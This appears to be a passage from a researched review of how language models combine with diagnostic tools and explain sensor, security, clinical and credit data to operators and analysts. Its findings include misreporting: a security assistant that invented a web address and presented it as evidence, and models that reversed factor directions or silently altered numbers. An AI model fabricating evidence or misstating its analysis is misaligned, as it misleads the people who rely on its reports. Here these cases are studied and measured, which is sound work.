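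These counts explain most of the shortfall. The specialist's label was right in 875 of the 1,050 cases. The combined answers lost 149 of those, made up of the 140 missed corrections and 9 cases where the model had agreed with the specialist and then changed its answer. They were right in 87 cases where the specialist was wrong:

875 − 149 + 87 = 813, or 77.4%

The models differed widely in how they treated the specialist.

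| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combined | Specialist's corrections accepted | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
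| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the specialist's corrections, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them and most of the specialist's mistakes. Their final scores differed by only one run, so accuracy alone would not show that they had failed in opposite ways. Ignoring the specialist did not lower Opus's score, because Opus alone was as accurate as the specialist, but it would have had 140 right answers instead of 125 if it had chosen the right source each time.

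The overall average also combines very different results for normal and faulty runs. The specialist raised a false alarm on 14 of the 25 normal runs, and the language models rejected most of those alarms. By a calculation from Kim's counts, the combined answers were right on 90% of normal runs, compared with 44% for the specialist. On runs with a real fault, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 91% for the specialist. Operators of a plant with frequent false alarms might therefore use the language model to check whether anything is wrong, but not to identify the fault.

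### What Kim varied

Kim tried several changes on the same 150 runs.

| Set-up | Combined accuracy | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Same instruction, plus the model's earlier answer | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Original prompt, with a random forest as the specialist | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

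The instruction told the models that both sources were fallible and that they should not automatically defer to either. It reduced harmful acceptances but increased missed corrections, because both depend on how readily a model gives up its first answer. A model that holds on more firmly protects its right answers and its wrong ones alike. When only one source was right, it was the specialist about three times as often, so holding on cost more than it saved. The instruction prevented 9 harmful acceptances and caused 21 more missed corrections. Showing the models their earlier answer as well prevented the last 6 harmful acceptances, at the price of 54 further missed corrections. (The earlier answer came just before the request for a decision, so its position may have added to its influence.)

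Changing the specialist made little difference. The random forest alone was right 84.0% of the time, and the combined answers were 5.7 percentage points less accurate.

Kim tested four of the models with more reasoning effort, which raised their accuracy alone by 5.2 points and their combined accuracy by only 2.2, a gain small enough to be chance. Combined accuracy was still 4.2 points below the better source, compared with 6.3 at the low setting, though neither shortfall was statistically clear in this smaller group. This was a fairly weak test of reasoning, since the reported number of reasoning tokens for Opus was typically zero even at the high setting.

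The prompt may explain many of the missed corrections. It warned that the label was not physical evidence, attributed it only to "an external diagnostic advisor", and omitted the specialist's accuracy, which was five in six. An engineer might also discount a label from an unnamed source with no stated accuracy. Kim acknowledges that the wording may have encouraged the models to discount the specialist, but did not test a prompt that stated its accuracy.

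Models can also trust a tool too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which researchers corrupted the tool outputs given to models from several families, including Qwen and Gemini. On average, the models adopted 68.0% of corrupted search results and 35.5% of corrupted results from running code. Sometimes they did so on questions they could answer correctly without a tool. The findings might differ from Kim's because a search result looks like information, while Kim's label looked like an opinion, but neither experiment tested this.

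### Evidence matched to the physics of the fault

Kim also tested whether better evidence helps a model keep a correct diagnosis when someone contradicts it. The experiment used vibration recordings from ball bearings, some with a damaged ball or ring. A defect in the outer ring produces a small shock each time a ball rolls over it. The rate of these shocks depends on the bearing's dimensions and speed, and a defect in the inner ring produces shocks at a different rate.

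A general summary described how the vibration energy was spread over broad frequency bands. A second version added the rate of shocks expected from each kind of defect and the strength of the vibration near that rate. In one recording, an outer-ring defect would produce 107.3 shocks a second and an inner-ring defect 162.1. The second summary included a peak at 108.4 per second, more than 23 times stronger than the vibration at nearby frequencies, which points to an outer-ring defect.

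Kim then told the models that an engineer who had inspected the machine suspected a different fault. Kim counted only recordings that a model had diagnosed correctly with both summaries, and subtracted the changes that also occurred in the repeat call. On average, the models dropped the correct diagnosis in 34% of these cases with the general summary and in 10% with the physics-based one. The rate fell most for Qwen 3.8, from 67% to 19%, and stayed at 21% for GLM-5.3. Each model's result is based on only 14 to 36 recordings.

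The second summary contained more information, so the result does not show that a better layout is enough. When Kim regrouped the Tennessee Eastman measurements by section of the plant without adding anything, the models were no better at resisting wrong advice. In another set of bearing recordings, physics-based evidence reduced the share of faults the models missed from 48.3% to 0.6%, but raised the share of healthy bearings they called faulty from 26.1% to 87.5%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The added evidence seems to have made the models readier to report a fault, but little better at telling the faults apart.

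A language model that resists bad advice may still not make good use of a specialist. Kim had enough specialist errors to analyse in 22 comparisons on two bearing datasets. The combined answers were clearly better than the stronger source in one comparison and clearly worse in three. The other 18 comparisons were inconclusive.

### How far the result reaches

Kim is the study's only author and has not yet released the code. To ensure enough disagreement to study, Kim required the specialist to make at least 15 errors on a separate set of runs, then preferred the candidate that was wrong more often when a language model was right. A plant's own specialist might leave much less room for improvement than the 9.4 points between 83.3% and 92.8%. The Tennessee Eastman test covered only five of the plant's faults.

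Another experiment from October 2026 found a similar pattern in software. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.7-Plus to identify the failed component in each of 375 failures of online systems built from many small services. Some of its tools ranked the components most likely to be at fault, and their top candidate was right in more than 80% of runs. The table shows how often the model discarded a right candidate or replaced a wrong one with the right answer.

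| Tools available | Right candidate discarded | Wrong candidate corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of culprits only | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Ranking and raw measurements | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Ranking and tools that analyse anomalies | 9.3% | 3.8% |

The model would have been more accurate in all three set-ups if it had accepted the tool's candidate. The comparable figures from Kim's test are 14.2% and 8.3%. The tools returned practically the same candidate whatever else was available, so the difference arose when the model decided whether to keep it. Luo and colleagues found that the model mostly used raw measurements to check the candidate, whereas the anomaly tools often gave it a different candidate that it chose instead.

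The diagnostic tool was not always the better source in these experiments. With no diagnostic tools, Qwen3.7-Plus wrote its own analysis in Python and found the failed component 85.4% of the time, slightly more often than with any set of ready-made tools. It took about 89 seconds per failure, compared with 36 seconds with the ranking alone.

### Reading a justification of the combined verdict

Kim's models returned only a label, so the experiment did not test how convincing or accurate their explanations would have been. If a system also required an explanation, the model would presumably justify the combined verdict. After a missed correction, that explanation would support the wrong fault even though another program in the same system had identified the right one. It might still agree with every sensor figure, as o1-preview's account of the worn catalyst did in the FaultExplainer test.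 An operator who saw only the explanation would not know that the two sources had disagreed.

In Kim's main test, there were 236 cases where the combined answer differed from the specialist's and one of the two was right. The specialist was right in 149 of them, or 63%. A well-argued reason for overruling the specialist is therefore weak evidence that overruling it was correct. The operator needs to see both labels and know how often each source is right on false alarms and on real faults. A general accuracy figure would not have shown that Kim's specialist was good at naming faults but poor at recognising a healthy plant.

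### Scores for following the tools

Several systems from 2026 let a language model choose which diagnostic tools to run, and tests of these systems often score how well the model uses the tools. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, connected ten language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to two tools for the Tennessee Eastman process. One tool was a single neural network, and the other was a group of networks that vote. The language models had to use the single network's answer if its confidence was at least 95%, and otherwise consult the group and report the alternatives.

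"Tool adherence" in this test measures only whether a model calls the tool that the rule requires, so a model could ignore the tool's result and still get full marks. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 as the most likely, at about 30%, and listed faults 21 and 9 as alternatives. It got full marks for adherence and five out of five for report quality, but half a mark for diagnosis, which means that the true fault was one of the alternatives. To its credit, the report stated how uncertain the diagnosis was.

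Even with perfect adherence, accuracy reached at most about 0.83. Liang and Sin conclude that the tools set this limit, which is plausible, but they did not score the tools alone on the same 100 cases with the same half marks. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether the language models' reports missed any diagnoses that the tools got right. That comparison exposed the problem in Kim's test.

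Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PHMForge*, set a broader test of 99 maintenance tasks with 39 tools. The best set-up, using Claude Code, completed 80.8% of them. Across the models tested, most failures came from poor planning, such as running tools in the wrong order or stopping too early. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that success fell to 25% without the tools, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when the questions were as vague as an operator's might be. Li and colleagues caution that the right answers to the fault and remaining-life tasks come from the same algorithms that the tools use. On those tasks, a model can score well by relying on a tool but can hardly gain credit for detecting that the tool is wrong.

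The best evidence that a language model can improve on a diagnostic tool comes from a system with much stricter rules. *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B the predictions of two trained classifiers for bearing and motor faults. The model must name the signal property in doubt and choose a fixed set of measurements before it receives any results. A conventional program then tests each measurement on examples with known faults, and counts the result as checked evidence only if the measurement identifies all of them.

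On two public datasets, the system corrected one classifier's errors in 19.9% of cases and introduced new errors in 10.2%, for a net gain of 9.7 points. On one of those datasets, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 36.3% when the researchers removed both the commitment rule and the check on known faults. The researchers had selected the public cases from larger sets, and the classifier was right in only about 40% of them, so it left far more errors to correct than Kim's specialist did. However, the system also beat the best competing method on 330 unselected recordings from a customer's production line, by more than 12 points in F1 score averaged over the classes.

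## Studies of operators, clinicians and systems in use

Control-room operators, nurses and security analysts already know the plant, patients or network that the data describe, so they can reject an explanation that doesn't fit, or ignore it and read the sensors themselves. Studies of these professionals are mostly small, and many record what they liked or used rather than whether they made better decisions.

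### Operators in mining and paper making

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tested explanations on site with 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper-pulp production. No language model wrote these explanations. The operators used a dashboard for a neural network that uses sensor readings to forecast how a process will develop. It forecast copper recovery in flotation, the stage that separates copper minerals from waste rock, and the pulp's Kappa number, which indicates how much lignin remains.

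The dashboard explained each forecast with charts. One showed how precise earlier forecasts had been, and another was a feature-importance grid of how much weight the network gave each sensor. Operators could also open a sensor's readings to see which moments had counted most toward the forecast.

*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the interviews from the same visits. Most operators did not understand the grid at first glance, though it helped them choose which sensors to examine first. Those who knew little about AI often took an important sensor to be a cause of the forecast result, so they were puzzled that past Kappa values were important for forecasting Kappa. The mining model also used inputs that operators never work with, such as the day of the month.

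Most operators in both plants thought the network could adjust the important inputs by itself to improve its results. A few thought it could change the process directly, perhaps because their existing control systems do. Some also mistook the range of past precision for the range in which copper recovery or Kappa ought to stay. Even after the researchers corrected this, operators generally didn't use the precision chart to judge a forecast.

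To test understanding, Brorsson and colleagues hid a new forecast and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only 2 of 7 pulp operators and 2 of 6 mining operators relied on feature importance or the weighted moments. (The paper elsewhere gives six pulp operators, so one of its counts must be wrong.) The others checked the sensors they normally use. All eight mining operators had trouble finding the information they needed, and the dashboard left out sensors they usually consult.

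Testing whether operators can predict the network's forecasts can't show how well the explanations worked, because an operator who is good at predicting the process can predict an accurate forecast without understanding the network. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including forecasts that turned out wrong. They also had no comparison group without explanations, and they ran the sessions outside the control room for safety. The study is better evidence about how operators misread explanations than about whether explanations improve their work.

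Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough, because operators needed explanations that suited them and the situation. A language model could fill some of the gaps, for example by explaining that the network only makes forecasts and does not control anything, or why past Kappa values help to predict the next one. But prose that links inputs to a prediction by cause and effect, as the credit letters of Van den Bulck and colleagues do, would encourage operators to mistake importance for causation.

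To build trust, Zhang and colleagues suggest explaining a prediction with the variables operators consider essential, even if the predictive model relies on others, so that operators can judge the prediction better. The risk is that a language model could easily write an explanation that is plausible to operators but unfaithful to the predictive model.

### Ratings at a power station

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* reports that five operators at the Boxberg coal power station in Germany were much more positive about feature importance. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed them a dashboard in September 2023 and interviewed each for about 15 minutes. Its anomaly detector learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When the plant behaves unusually, the detector reproduces the readings poorly, and the size of each sensor's error determines its share of the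 anomaly.

All five operators gave the chart of these shares the highest rating for helpfulness. They also liked a graph comparing a sensor's actual readings with what the detector treated as normal, because their control system had no direct equivalent.

Results at Boxberg may have differed from those at the mine and the pulp mill because the Boxberg operators wanted to know where to send a colleague to look. A list of odd sensors is enough for that, even without a cause. Another possible reason is that they only rated the chart, whereas the mining and pulp operators had to use theirs to make a prediction. Dix and colleagues did not test whether anyone found a fault faster or more often, so their conclusion that the results "confirm the value of these techniques" applies only to perceived value.

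The interviews also led to the idea of summarising the charts in a short paragraph. The researchers added this summary afterwards, so none of the five operators rated it. The dashboard generates the summary from a template and describes any anomaly score above the 75th percentile as "very high". If the percentile is calculated from all recorded anomalies, a quarter of them would be described that way.

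### What nuclear researchers had not tested

Idaho National Laboratory has considered adding a chatbot to VIPER, its software for predicting maintenance needs at nuclear plants. Operators could then ask about the plant's condition instead of collecting the sensor data themselves. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, June 2025) reviewed research on what would make operators trust such a system. Of the 41 papers it covered on automation, AI and language models, 21 concerned trustworthiness, nine the system's performance, six perceived risk and five the operator's skill.

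The review lists many open questions. Nobody had studied how the risks specific to running a nuclear plant affect trust in a language model, though in other settings higher risk sometimes made people rely on automation more and sometimes less. Researchers also didn't know how best to display a model's confidence on an operator's screen. Yamani and colleagues adopt a formula in which trust depends on the user's general readiness to trust and on how trustworthy the system seems in the situation, but the form of that relationship was unknown.

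In their review, Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which an AI's performance predicted trust, but so did its reputation, apparent personality and human-like qualities. An operator might therefore trust a chatbot more because it writes pleasantly, even if it is no more accurate. Yamani and colleagues also note that an operator may reach a wrong conclusion after missing a chatbot's error, or stop using the chatbot after noticing one.

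The laboratory announced experiments on whether colour-coding a model's answers changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. It also planned to compare university students with its own employees, though neither group would necessarily represent control-room operators. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026. No published trial seems to have tested whether plant operators diagnose faults better with a language model's explanation than without one.

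### Text and graphs in neonatal intensive care

An older project in medicine, BabyTalk, tested whether prose helps professionals interpret sensor data. Researchers in Scotland wrote software that summarised about 45 minutes of readings from newborns in intensive care. The program found trends and events in the signals, chose which to mention and assembled sentences by rule, without a language model.

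In a trial that Portet and colleagues reported in 2009, doctors and nurses saw a baby's data as graphs, a summary written by a human expert or a summary written by a computer program, and then chose what to do for the baby. They chose best with the expert's summary, and about equally well with the program's summary and the graphs. Law and colleagues reported in 2005 that staff also made better choices with human-written text than with graphs, although the staff said they preferred the graphs.

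These results show that good prose can improve clinical decisions, and that a clinician's preference is a poor guide to which format works. The implications for current language models are less clear. These models write more fluently than the BabyTalk program did, but the human experts also knew which events mattered for the baby's care, and a model can write fluently without knowing that.

Explanations of a diagnosis have had less encouraging results with clinicians, whose accuracy they did not improve in the 2024 melanoma study.

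### What security analysts asked GPT-4

Researchers have more data on cybersecurity, where language models were in daily use by 2023. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software produces a stream of alerts, most of them harmless, and analysts decide which to pursue.

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Analysts asked about computer commands in 31% of them, often by pasting one in and asking what it does. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, and 11% concerned code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

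Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence and context to recommendations. That may be true, but even analysts who wanted a verdict would have had little reason to ask GPT-4 for one, because it usually couldn't have known whether a command was normal on a particular customer's network. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

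The questions they did ask were much easier for the model than naming the cause of an event from a partial summary. What a command does depends mostly on its text, which was in the prompt, and on general documentation, which was probably in the training data.

The Australian research agency CSIRO studied security analysts' use of GPT-4 but did not measure how often the answers were right, or whether analysts worked faster or caught more attacks. Use grew from fewer than 10 questions a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, though one analyst accounted for about 600 of the questions. Another stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others continued despite apparent errors. Errors that nobody noticed would not affect how much analysts used it. CSIRO plans to follow up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts, according to its *AI cybersecurity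 study*.

### Draft reports on 108 security alerts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a more recent field study, shows what analysts at a large university's security centre do when a language-model assistant investigates an alert and reaches its own verdict. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and designed the assistant around the centre's routine. It looks up suspicious addresses, searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts the report analysts would otherwise write. It ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that the centre could host itself.

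Six experienced analysts used the system on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026. They kept all or part of its text in 91% of their final reports. They agreed with its verdict in 67% of cases and kept its recommendation in 69%. The counts in the paper are enough to reconstruct how the verdicts changed.

| Assistant's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
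|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts often overruled the assistant, but almost always to lower the level of alarm. They never overturned any of its 38 "benign" verdicts. Nobody independently checked these verdicts, so they could include missed attacks, although all 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. The analysts' agreement is not independent evidence that the assistant was correct, because they read its draft before deciding.

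When the analysts disagreed with the assistant, they often had information that it lacked. Of the 26 uncertain cases that they closed as benign, 15 were the same alert about a tunnelling service, which lets outsiders reach a computer through an encrypted connection. Students at the university routinely set up such tunnels. This makes "benign" the best guess, but it doesn't show whether a particular tunnel belongs to a student or an intruder.

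In 26 of the 108 reports, the analyst deleted a statement of uncertainty that the assistant had included, so later readers would have seen a definite conclusion where the language model's output was tentative. The analyst may have had good reason to be sure. Either way, these deletions show that a confident report does not always come from an overconfident model.

### Evidence that analysts could check

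Banstola and colleagues believe that analysts adopted the assistant because they could verify its work easily. At first, it reported its lookup results only as text, and analysts used it on just three alerts in the first four weeks. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could not generate images, so analysts knew it hadn't invented the page. Use rose soon afterwards, and the assistant handled almost half of the centre's alerts in the last four weeks.

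The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is weak because it includes only three alerts from before the change. Screenshots also prove less than they seem to, because a genuine screenshot of a lookup can accompany a false conclusion. In one case, the text of an alert linked to a known piece of malware as background information. The assistant looked it up and reported it as though it were on the university computer, although nothing connected the two.

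The assistant also invented evidence once. The alert concerned a suspicious pattern in web addresses, and the draft named a specific address that matched the pattern but appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. That is fair for this analyst, but in 91 of the 108 cases analysts sent the assistant no messages after the initial request.

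How much of a draft analysts kept depended partly on its format. With the original instructions, the typical final report was 69.8% similar to its draft, on a scale where a complete rewrite scores about 50%. The score was 94.2% when the researchers changed only the layout, and 98.2% with instructions that analysts had written themselves. Analysts weren't assigned to these versions at random, but because the score can change with layout, it is weak evidence of a draft's accuracy.

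The claim that the assistant saved 30% to 50% of analysts' time is also uncertain, because the researchers had only the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Self-reports about speed can be wrong, as they were in the XAIstories survey. With the assistant, the three main users took a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes to close an alert, including interruptions. The slowest had estimated that a routine alert took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, so that analyst may have saved no time on routine alerts.

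The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists a 37% cut in investigation time for HuntGPT, a 2023 system that lets analysts discuss an anomaly detector's output with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It notes that the evaluation was small. Banstola and colleagues cite a test by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained errors, but working with the model could reduce analysts' effort and make their summaries more readable.

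### What practitioners say they want

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security-centre staff, all with experience of language models, at 17 organisations. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation. Their usual problem is false alarms, but they feared delegating more to a language model would lead them to miss real attacks.

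The interview findings may differ from those of the university study, where analysts let an assistant investigate nearly half of the alerts, because the participants were different and the university analysts had an assistant that could search their own logs. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of the opinions concern older models. The interviewers also presented overreliance as one of five risks to discuss, which may have made it more prominent. Despite their doubts, the practitioners were strongly willing to adopt language models, partly because they felt that competition left them little choice, so adoption is weak evidence that a tool improves security.

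### Cloud engineers and plausible causes

When an online service fails, an on-call engineer has to find the cause quickly from alerts, logs and measurements. Microsoft researchers tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on this work in an early study, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), using more than 40,000 of the company's past incidents. The engineers responsible for some of those incidents judged how useful the suggested causes and remedies were. The researchers described the models as effective, but on-call engineers were not yet using them to resolve incidents.

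*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) described RCACopilot, a system that one Microsoft team had used for several months. Engineers define diagnostic steps for each type of alert. The system runs those steps when an alert arrives, and a language model uses the results to predict the category of the cause and explain it. The part that runs the diagnostic steps had already been in use for more than four years. Several months of use suggest that the team found the predictions useful, but don't show that the predictions helped it fix failures sooner.

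Language models still invent causes for system failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests them on incident reports, which often contain little technical evidence. In one case, users could not upload files because someone had changed the configuration of the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The language model correctly identified file upload as the affected part but attributed the failure to a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database".

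That answer still scored high on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, two standard measures that count the words and phrases a text shares with the correct answer. Many incident reports have the form "A happened because of B", and a model can earn much of the score by describing A. The on-call engineer already knows that uploads are failing and needs to know the cause. This is another reason to be wary of explanation scores that don't measure separately whether the cause is correct.

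### Repeated grades from the same watch data

Companies now offer language models that interpret data from people's watches. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for connecting health data to ChatGPT, in January 2026, when it was available only to people on a waiting list. His column, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), names the products he tested but not the model versions.

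Fowler connected ten years of data to ChatGPT Health, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. It gave an F. After Fowler added medical records, the grade for cardiovascular health rose to a D. Fowler's doctor disagreed and considered the risk of a heart attack very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment "baseless".

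ChatGPT Health relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates can be too low, by 13% on average. The resting heart rate readings also shifted sharply whenever Fowler got a new watch. ChatGPT Health treated these shifts as information about Fowler's heart, but a new watch can change the readings while the heart stays the same, as with the thermocouple that the Argonne operators altered.

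When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT Health's grades ranged from F to B. They were all for the same heart, so at least some were wrong by any standard. With the same kind of data, Claude's grades ranged only from C to B−, but they weren't necessarily correct. Topol had also questioned some of the analysis behind Claude's C, and Claude had given Fowler's VO2 max a D+ without enough caveats about the measurement.

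ChatGPT Health failed to retain Fowler's age and sex across conversations and sometimes left out recent blood tests, so it may have based its grades on different data each time. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the large swings in grades, but that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation. Anthropic said some variation is inherent in chatbots. Both companies said their products do not diagnose illness, but both products had given a grade when asked. Fowler found ChatGPT Health more useful for drawing charts and for narrower questions, such as how activity had changed after having children.

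This test used one person's data and had no fixed number of repeats, so it can't show how often other users would get unstable grades. OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, summarises the same test, so it isn't independent confirmation. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* is a separate complaint, also based on one person's experience.

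OpenAI had told Fowler that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. The service opened to users in the United States on July 23, 2026 (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), and reached Android phones in November (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026). The January grades may not represent these later versions, and the wider release does not show that repeated answers now agree. Apple has begun a year-long study of how people trust AI and use it for health advice (AppleInsider, *Apple launches study into AI health advice*, 2026), but measuring trust alone would not show whether the advice is right.

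## Tests of ways to reduce wrong explanations

The simplest way to prevent wrong explanations is to tell the language model to use only the numbers it is given. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. The system it describes explains credit decisions with phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023. The prompt lists the four factors that moved the risk estimate most and states whether each increased or decreased it. In the paper's example, an applicant who earned $92,000 a year asked to borrow $92,000, and the estimated risk of default was 94%. The size of the loan had raised that estimate by far the most, but phi-2's explanation omitted it and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate.

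A single case from an old model can't establish an error rate, but the same kind of mistake occurs in larger tests. In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues had five models explain unfavourable decisions. The two small models correctly stated whether a factor counted for or against the person only 71% to 76% of the time. Across all five models, 86% of the direction errors presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

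Pratama and Tseng propose having a program check each text the model writes. The program would confirm that the text names only the factors supplied, gives each one the right direction and includes the largest. If any check failed, the applicant would get a template letter instead. These checks would have stopped the letter in the example, but the researchers haven't tried them on a larger sample.

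### The four-layer audit

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, tested a fuller set of checks in August. They trained Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that runs on a laptop, to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college, and to explain the estimate. Gemma learned from texts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had put a statistical model's results into prose. The method behind those results splits each estimate into contributions, as SHAP does, but leaves a residual for whatever it can't assign to an input. For one student, the breakdown in percentage points, rounded to one decimal place, was

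22.9 − 4.6 − 4.1 + 3.8 + 3.1 − 1.6 + 2.0 = 21.5

The first number is the average effect, the −4.6 is the contribution of attending a private school, and the last number on the left is the residual. The courses would therefore raise this student's chance of going to college by 21.5 percentage points.

The audit has four layers:

1. The breakdown must add up to the stated estimate, and every number in the prose must come from the breakdown.
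2. The features cited must be the influential ones.
3. The advice must match the statistical model's decision, or the right decision where the researchers know it.
4. The text must not recommend the courses to a student they would harm.

While preparing the training material, Pan and colleagues revised each DeepSeek text that failed the audit until it passed. They ended up with about 7,300 texts for under $4. Once Gemma was writing the explanations, they used the audit only to score them, and did not correct or block those that failed.

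On 1,834 real students, 98.8% of Gemma's texts passed the first layer of checks, which only compares Gemma's prose with a breakdown that Gemma also wrote. Most failures were small, such as the wrong direction word for a minor contribution. The residual also makes the required sum easy to reach. If Gemma had put the private school's contribution at −2.6, a residual of zero would still have brought the total to 21.5.

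The results for the other layers were weaker. Gemma's most important feature matched the statistical model's for 81% of students. Gemma recommended the courses to every student, including the 34 for whom the statistical model had recommended against them. Its decisions still agreed with the statistical model's 98.1% of the time because negative recommendations were so rare.

Nobody knows the true effect of the courses on a real student, so Pan and colleagues also simulated students whose true effects they had set. When Gemma learned from a statistical model's estimates, 99.8% of its texts passed the first layer, but on average 26% of the features it cited had no influence on the effect. This share varied widely between simulations. In a simulation where the treatment helped 97% of students, Gemma recommended it to every student it would clearly harm. The statistical model had already recommended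 it to 93% of those students. When Gemma learned from the true effects, it cited no irrelevant features but still recommended the treatment to 29% of the students it would harm. Most of the errors therefore came from the statistical model, and checking the text against the breakdown could not reveal them.

### Templates and claims fixed in advance

Another option is to stop the language model from writing the numbers. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, compared seven ways of reporting clinical trials with Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each method produced 120 reports on the same 30 trials. Reviewers who didn't know which method produced each report judged whether it gave the right direction of the trial's result.

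| Method | Right | Reversed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 103 | 14 | 3 |
| Instruction to be faithful | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Fixed output format | 103 | 13 | 4 |
| Retrieval (the model must cite the evidence) | 102 | 6 | 12 |
| Second pass to check the draft | 98 | 11 | 11 |
| Template, with contents chosen by the model | 102 | 17 | 1 |
| Claims fixed before writing | 116 | 0 | 4 |

The template did no better than free writing, because it printed whatever the model had selected. The last method leaves the model much less to decide. A program first fixes each claim's source, numbers and direction, and how strongly the report may state it. The program then prints the results, and the model writes only the connecting sentences. The zero in the table is partly by design, because the program copies a direction that is already known. The program therefore also copies any error in the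 original analysis into the report.

Fixing the claims was also faster. In a second test, with reports on brain scans, DeepSeek took 77 seconds per report with fixed claims, 112 when writing freely and 295 with a checking pass.

In one of the brain-scan analyses, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 did after the researchers adjusted for body-mass index, which defines the two groups. A template could print 10,041 accurately and still mislead the reader, so Fan and colleagues' program treats the two counts as a single claim. For a SHAP narrative, a similar program could set words like "slightly" as well as the figures.

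*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes verifying each number in a language model's output. It cites an experiment in which a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Similarly, language models narrating falsified SHAP tables changed the signs back to sensible ones.

### A second model as checker

Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, had one language model write explanations and another accept or reject them. The researchers read the explanations themselves to establish which were wrong. With gpt-oss-20b as the writer, 209 of 940 were. Qwen3-30B rejected 182 of these and let 27 through, and it also refused 18 of the 731 sound ones. The share of wrong explanations reaching a reader would fall from 22% to

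27 / (713 + 27) ≈ 3.6%

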